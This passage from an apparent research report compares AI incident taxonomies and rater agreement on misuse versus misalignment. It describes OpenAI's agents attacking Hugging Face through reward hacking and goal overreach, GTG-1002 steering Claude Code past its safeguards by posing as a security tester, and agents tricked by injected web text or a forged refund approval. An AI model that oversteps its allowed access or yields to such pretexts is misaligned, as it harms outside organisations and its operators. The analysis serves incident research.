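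These readings are compatible because they describe different parties. OpenAI did not want the attack, its agents carried it out on purpose, and its precautions were inadequate. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security. But none of the fields in the table is well suited to recording the organisational failure. Hoffmann's "failures of human oversight" would record it, and so would "assurance" in CSETv0's separate field for technical causes.

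### GTG-1002, an attack that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps. They got around Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a security company testing defences.

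In both events, AI agents did most of the work of breaking into outside organisations. The main difference is that people wanted the harm in GTG-1002 and nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack on Hugging Face. The author assigned the labels for both events in this comparison.

| Field | Hugging Face | GTG-1002 | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSETv0, intent | Accident | Deliberate or expected | Yes |
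| CSETv1, going by the question | Not for harm | For harm, and the intended harm occurred | Yes |
| CSETv1, going by the definition | Not for harm | Not for harm, if "the AI" means Claude | No |
| GMF, failures | Unsafe exposure or access; reward hacking | Unsafe exposure or access | Only by technical cause |
| MIT, entity | AI | Human or AI | Depends on the rater |
| MIT, intent | Intentional | Intentional | No |
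| Registry, causal role | Agent acted | Agent acted, but open to dispute | Probably not |
| Registry, disclosure class | Safety failure | In the wild | Yes |
| ROGUE-AI, adversary | None | Owner | Yes |
| ROGUE-AI, root cause | Goal overreach | Manipulation | Yes |

Under the MIT fields, the Hugging Face attack and GTG-1002 could both be labelled "AI" and "intentional". A rater could defend either "human" or "AI" as the entity for GTG-1002, as with the cloned voice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's classifier could well choose "AI", because many news reports emphasised how little the people had done. The intent labels would differ only if the rater used OpenAI's intent for Hugging Face.

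The registry's causal role has a similar problem, because it has no option for a person who directs an agent. "Human acted on output" would fit GTG-1002's operators when they read Claude's findings and approved the next step. But Claude carried out most of those steps, so "agent acted" seems closer. The disclosure class separates the events much better, since it depends on whether an adversary was involved.

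ROGUE-AI's adversary field separates the two events most clearly. The value "Owner" means that the person in charge of the agent was hostile, which is true of GTG-1002 and false of OpenAI. CSETv0 also separates them if the rater counts the spies as a responsible party. If the rater counts only Anthropic, Claude's behaviour was unexpected and both events are classified as accidents.

Fields about what people wanted or expected generally separate the two events, while fields about what the agents did often do not. The attack on Hugging Face also shows that the first kind can be hard to fill in. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but not who was running it. It wrote of an "attacker" who might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open one without restrictions.

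A rater with only this account would probably have given the attack most of GTG-1002's labels: "deliberate or expected", "in the wild" and a hostile owner. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own, which made all of those labels wrong. "Agent acted" would have stayed the same, because Hugging Face could establish from its own logs that agents had carried out the attack, but not whether anybody had wanted them to.

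Timing could also affect what a database records. If the OECD's monitor had created an entry from the disclosure on 16 July, the entry would probably have closed to new articles the day before OpenAI came forward, because the monitor has a four-day limit on adding them.

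## Why raters disagree and whether graded scores would help

A remedy for disagreement works only if it addresses the reason raters disagree. New facts settled whether an outside attacker was behind the Hugging Face attack, but they would help much less with classifying the Cline attack, where the rule for choosing a causal role is unclear.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Raters may disagree because the reports omit facts, such as what a manager knew or what an agent's log contained. Even when the reports include the facts, the definitions may be vague. An incident may also have several causes when the field allows only one. Or raters may weigh the same facts differently because they have different values or experience.

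These explanations can apply together, but they predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time:

| Why raters disagree | More evidence | A better codebook | Several labels allowed | Raters with another background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports omit facts | Agreement rises | Little change, unless a rule tells raters what to assume | Little change | Little change, unless they know more about the case |
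| Definitions are vague | Little change | Agreement rises | Uncertain, since each label is still vague | They may read the same words differently |
| Several causes compete | Agreement may fall | Agreement rises, but the record loses some causes | Agreement rises | They may prefer a different cause |
| Values or experience differ | Little change | Agreement rises somewhat | Agreement rises only if they accept each other's labels | Labels shift in a consistent direction |

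More evidence could reduce agreement between raters. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Raters who knew only this would probably all blame the detector. But nobody had to confirm the alert before the armed response, and a rater who learns this has two causes to choose from. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives the case a single primary failure mode, a reliability failure, and mentions the missing confirmation step without counting it.

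A better codebook can also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. If raters follow Hoffmann's rule and treat borderline cases as unintentional, they will agree about those cases even if somebody meant the harm. To find such errors, researchers would have to compare the labels with facts that came out later, for example in court.

Differences in values are harder to isolate. The codebook in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) lists the public's lack of trust in AI as a possible cause of an incident, such as when more than 56,000 parents in South Korea opposed AI textbooks. A rater who shared the parents' worries would probably name the textbook plan as the cause, and more facts about the dispute might not change that rater's answer. The AI Incident Database's editors also see annotators' backgrounds as one source of variation. A direct test would be to give the same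 incidents to different groups, such as engineers and lawyers, and check whether one group consistently blamed people more often.

### Engineers with a revised rulebook

Agreement can be high when raters have good evidence and clear rules. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 failures in services that run AI models. Two raters labelled about a fifth of them using a draft rulebook with four root causes, such as infrastructure failures and model configuration failures. They discussed their disagreements and refined the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. The researchers had 31 of these incidents labelled again independently, and the two sets of labels matched on about 90% (kappa 0.89).

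Those two figures are slightly inconsistent, because a 90% match with four labels can't give a kappa above about 0.87. The match may have been 29 out of 31 (94%), or the raters may have used finer labels. Agreement was high in either case.

The engineers probably had much better evidence than someone reading news reports, but they also had a revised rulebook, so the study can't show which mattered more. Also, none of the four causes requires judging whether anyone wanted the harm.

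### Two coders and 1,331 incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two researchers independently coded a random 150 of the 1,331 incidents. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the primary failure mode (Krippendorff's alpha), and 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag marking a plausible worst case (Cohen's kappa).

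By Krippendorff's convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. The alpha for failure modes is 0.67, at the bottom of that range, and the researchers treat every finding that depends on these modes as provisional. If the 150 incidents had the same mix of failure modes as the full collection, the coders would agree by chance about 18% of the time. An alpha of 0.67 would then mean that they chose the same mode in about 73% of the incidents and different modes in the rest, or about 40 incidents.

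Raters agreed least on two distinctions. The first is between breaking the norms of a setting, as when a chatbot discusses adult topics with 13-year-olds, and breaking rules or regulations. The second is between improper and malicious use, which depends largely on intent. The researchers call these distinctions "inherently contested", which suggests that the definitions are vague or that raters have different values. But raters could also disagree because they lack facts, since a news report may not show whether a teenager who misused an app wanted to hurt anyone.

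These disputes hardly affect the totals for the larger families of failure modes, because each boundary lies within a single family. Norm violations and rule-breaking are both deployment failures (779 incidents), and improper and malicious use are both misuse (297). The counts within a family are less reliable. Norm violations lead with 398 incidents, compared with 227 for rule-breaking, but reclassifying 86 norm violations as rule-breaking would reverse the order.

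Merging the disputed labels is therefore an easy way to raise alpha, but merging improper and malicious use would also remove the distinction that people interested in intent care about most.

### Perfect agreement on 20 incidents

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 AI system failures into six classes, such as infrastructure, integration, and safety and compliance. An engineer at Meta then labelled 20 of them without seeing Bajaj's labels or any worked examples. The two agreed on all 20, so kappa was 1.00.

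The engineer nevertheless identified four incidents as ambiguous. In two of them, a model hallucinated legal advice or citations, and the consequence was legal liability. Both raters classified these two by consequence rather than mechanism, choosing "safety and compliance". The other two were a Waymo error in unusual lighting and a slowdown of Amazon's Alexa.

Bajaj reasonably concludes that the classes are clear enough for experts to use consistently, but the four cases also show that raters can agree on a label while recognising that another would fit. They may simply share a habit for resolving such conflicts. Raters with different training might choose labels by mechanism instead. Bajaj discloses that the engineer also wrote one of the papers the study cites, so the two may have had similar ideas about AI failures.

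The raters also had an easier task than most. The engineer read incident descriptions, which seem to contain strong clues to the right class that conflicting news articles may lack. Bajaj's keyword program picked the author's label from the descriptions and titles for 49 of the 50 incidents. However, Bajaj had developed the keywords on these same incidents, so the result is weak evidence of how well the program would classify new ones. The legal cases may have been even easier, because "hallucinated legal or medical citations" is a published subtype of safety and compliance, but it is unclear whether the engineer saw the subtypes.

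### Several causes for 202 incidents

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* coded 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC. Two researchers read a first batch independently, met to resolve disagreements, and repeated this for five more weeks, refining the codes as they went. An incident could have several causes and responsible parties.

Their account of the method includes no exact-match rate or kappa. A single figure for the whole period would be hard to interpret because the codes changed from week to week. A figure for the last batch, based on ratings made before discussion, would be more useful.

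The counts for each group of causes give an idea of how often causes compete:

| Group of causes | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Technical | 25 |
| Developers' decisions | 10 |
| People using or reacting to AI | 69 |
| Organisations | 117 |
| Governments | 8 |
| No information about the cause | 15 |

The total is 244, which is 42 more than the number of incidents. If each incident counts once per group, at most 42 of the 187 incidents with a known cause (22%) have causes in more than one group. At most 8% of Li and colleagues' incidents had failures at several stages, but the two studies use different groups, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the incidents themselves.

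### Why the figures can't be ranked

It would be easy to put these results in order and conclude that Bajaj's categories are the clearest. The conditions were too different for that:

| Study | Incidents compared | Raters | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, failure mode | 150 | Two members of the research team | The team developed the codebook in a pilot | Alpha 0.67 |
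| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, root cause | 31 | Five engineers and an independent relabelling | Rulebook revised after a pilot | Kappa 0.89 |
| Bajaj, failure class | 20 | The author and an outside engineer | Class definitions only | Kappa 1.00 |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, causes | 202 | Two researchers | Weekly discussion | None given |

The small samples alone make a ranking unreliable. Raters who match on only 86% of incidents in the long run would still match on all 20 incidents in a sample about 5% of the time. At Bajaj's level of chance agreement, an 86% match would give a kappa of about 0.82, below the 0.89 for the inference services. The 0.89 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00.

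The labels also differ in difficulty. It is harder to decide whether a teenager was malicious than whether a server ran out of memory. Even when the same two coders labeled the same 150 incidents, with figures of 0.67 for failure modes and 0.73 for harms, it is not clear that failure modes were harder to code, because the margin of error on the lower figure is roughly 0.09 either way.

### Standard categories or several schemes

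One response to disagreement is to refine the categories and have everyone use them. The case for this is strongest when a label has legal consequences. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the EU AI Act gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. A company can't choose its deadline from competing definitions. Measuring trends also requires definitions that stay the same, unlike those in CSET's two schemes.

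Definitions can improve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. "Knowingly" is meant broadly and covers harm that arises for reasons in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse. Harm that depends on circumstances the system couldn't know about counts as a mistake, as when an AI jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

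A rater could use this distinction without speculating about what an AI "wants", but it doesn't fit every case well. The agent that deleted files after misreading a folder name had the name available, so a rater could blame its training and choose "misalignment", although most people would call this a mistake. Outsiders also rarely know enough about the training to decide.

More generally, Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories can cover every incident without overlapping and still be specific enough to be informative. Revising the categories as technology changes also makes old and new records harder to compare.

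McGregor would instead keep several schemes, since reasonable people can differ. Sidhu and colleagues largely agree where schemes answer different questions, but they think regulators must eventually reconcile their definitions of an incident. In the Baltimore case, the developer needs to know why its detector mistook chips for a gun, while the school needs to know why police arrived before anyone had checked. They don't need to agree on which cause was the main one.

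*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* applies similar reasoning within one framework. It recommends that when a factor could belong either to the system or to its surroundings, the analyst use whichever category best helps identify a fix. This makes sense for an investigation, but it could reduce agreement, since two raters with different fixes in mind would choose different labels.

Offering several schemes doesn't help much when two raters disagree about the same field of the same scheme. Some disagreements may come from unclear definitions rather than reasonable differences of opinion. If a clearer definition makes a disagreement disappear, the raters probably had the same values.

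### Misuse and misalignment as matters of degree

A third approach is to let raters record more than one cause. Aviation investigators do this with the HFACS framework, which classifies causes at four levels, from a pilot's unsafe act up to the airline's organisation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a comparable chain of causes for AI agents. If malicious text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, the record can include both the text and the developer's failure to filter it.

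Unlike multiple labels, graded scores could distinguish a main cause from a minor one. A rater could give an incident 0.9 for misuse and 0.2 for misalignment instead of ticking both. The MIT AI Risk Initiative proposes similar scores for the relevance of its categories.

Several writers have questioned the categories themselves, mostly with future disasters in mind. In his 2023 post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is existential risk), David Krueger argues that most of the danger is structural, like climate change. He also emphasises reckless and negligent deployment, which fits neither label well. Richard Ngo asks in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* whether to abandon the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

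Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, calls a bad outcome misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it, and an accident if nobody in power wanted it. Grace then describes a case in which Bob gets a great business from a misaligned AI while the AI gets the future, at everyone else's expense. The outcome required both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment.

Arguably, it is still useful to know whether people got the result they wanted. For example, somebody who tries to seize power with an AI and loses control of it has caused an accident, whatever the original plan. But this doesn't settle Bob's case, because he got what he wanted.

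*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats alignment as a matter of degree, since an AI's goals can be more or less close to those of its designers, its users or some other group. This is plausible, but the degree of alignment describes the system overall rather than its part in a particular harm. An agent could follow its owner's wishes in nearly everything and still cause a disaster the one time it didn't.

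For misuse, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents a user's effective capability with AI as

C_user,eff = f_amp(C_user, C_AI, X)

C_user is what the user can do unaided, C_AI is the AI's capability, and X is any outside access available to the assisted user. The formula is only schematic, and measuring the AI's contribution requires a comparison with an explicit baseline. Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work for GTG-1002 doesn't provide that baseline, because it doesn't show what the group could have done with more staff and no AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also treats misuse and misalignment as distinct mechanisms that can occur together, which supports recording both but not placing them at opposite ends of one scale.

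Graded scores can still be reduced to yes-or-no labels in the final data. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a language model scored workplace tasks from 0 (not mentioned in the report) to 3 (exposed to AI and involved in the incident). The researchers kept only the tasks that scored 3, so the results depended only on whether a task received that score.

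### What a score of 0.5 could mean

Suppose an online shop tells its AI support agent to refund no more than $100, but the payment system doesn't enforce the limit. A customer pastes in a message that looks like a manager's approval for $5,000, and the agent pays. Three raters, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each give the incident 0.5 for misuse.

| Rater | Reason for 0.5 | Effect of an email log proving forgery | What ten such incidents would mean |
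|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The customer may have forged the approval, or the shop may have sent it by mistake | Her score rises to 1 | About five cases of misuse |
| Ben | The customer forged it, but the missing limit was half the cause | His score stays at 0.5 | Ten cases of misuse, each with a system fault |
| Chloe | The shop sent it by mistake, and the customer suspected this but used it anyway | Her account is wrong, and she has to start again | Ten cases of weak intent |

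The raters gave the same score but disagree about whether the customer forged anything. If a database added up ten such scores, the total would be five cases of misuse, which makes sense only on Ana's interpretation.

Ben's score is also hard to justify if the forgery and the missing limit were both necessary. Removing either would then have prevented the whole loss, so there is no obvious reason to assign half to each. Equal shares would make more sense if two causes had added to the loss separately, for example if the forgery accounted for $2,500 and a billing error for the other $2,500.

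Separate fields would handle this better. One could record whether the customer wanted, expected or only suspected an improper payment, a second could record how strong the evidence for this is, and a third could record whether a system fault contributed. For the customer's intent, Ana would enter "unclear", Ben "wanted" and Chloe "suspected", but all three would record the missing limit. Their disagreement would be easy to find, and an email log could settle much of it.

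Some schemes already do part of this. GMF's "known" and "potential" labels record certainty separately from the type of failure, and Kumar and colleagues keep their flag for debatable roles separate from the role itself. Allmendinger and colleagues use one field to record whether the harm arose from misuse and another to record whether the misuser was the deployer, a user or a third party. They define misuse by the purpose the provider intended, so raters don't have to judge how strongly the user wanted the harm. They also warn against copying a database's description of a system's purpose, because in misuse cases that description often gives the misuser's aim.

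Separate fields don't remove every forced choice. Allmendinger and colleagues also have raters choose the one layer where the harm first arose, such as the system's own behaviour or the way people used it. The refund could fit either layer. Adding fields gives raters more chances to disagree, as in ROGUE-AI, and it can't supply a missing email log or settle whether suspecting a mistake is as bad as forging an approval.

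Scores are most useful in a field where they have only one meaning. Mengesha and colleagues use scores this way for trends in harm, though not for the causes of single incidents. They draw many possible values from their uncertain estimates and report how often the draws lead to each category, such as "escalating" or "receding". They give no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

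A rater could similarly give a 70% probability that a customer forged an approval. Researchers could later check such scores by seeing whether about 70% of the incidents with that score involved forgery. They could not check a score of 0.7 for "misuse" this way unless raters had first agreed on what it measured.
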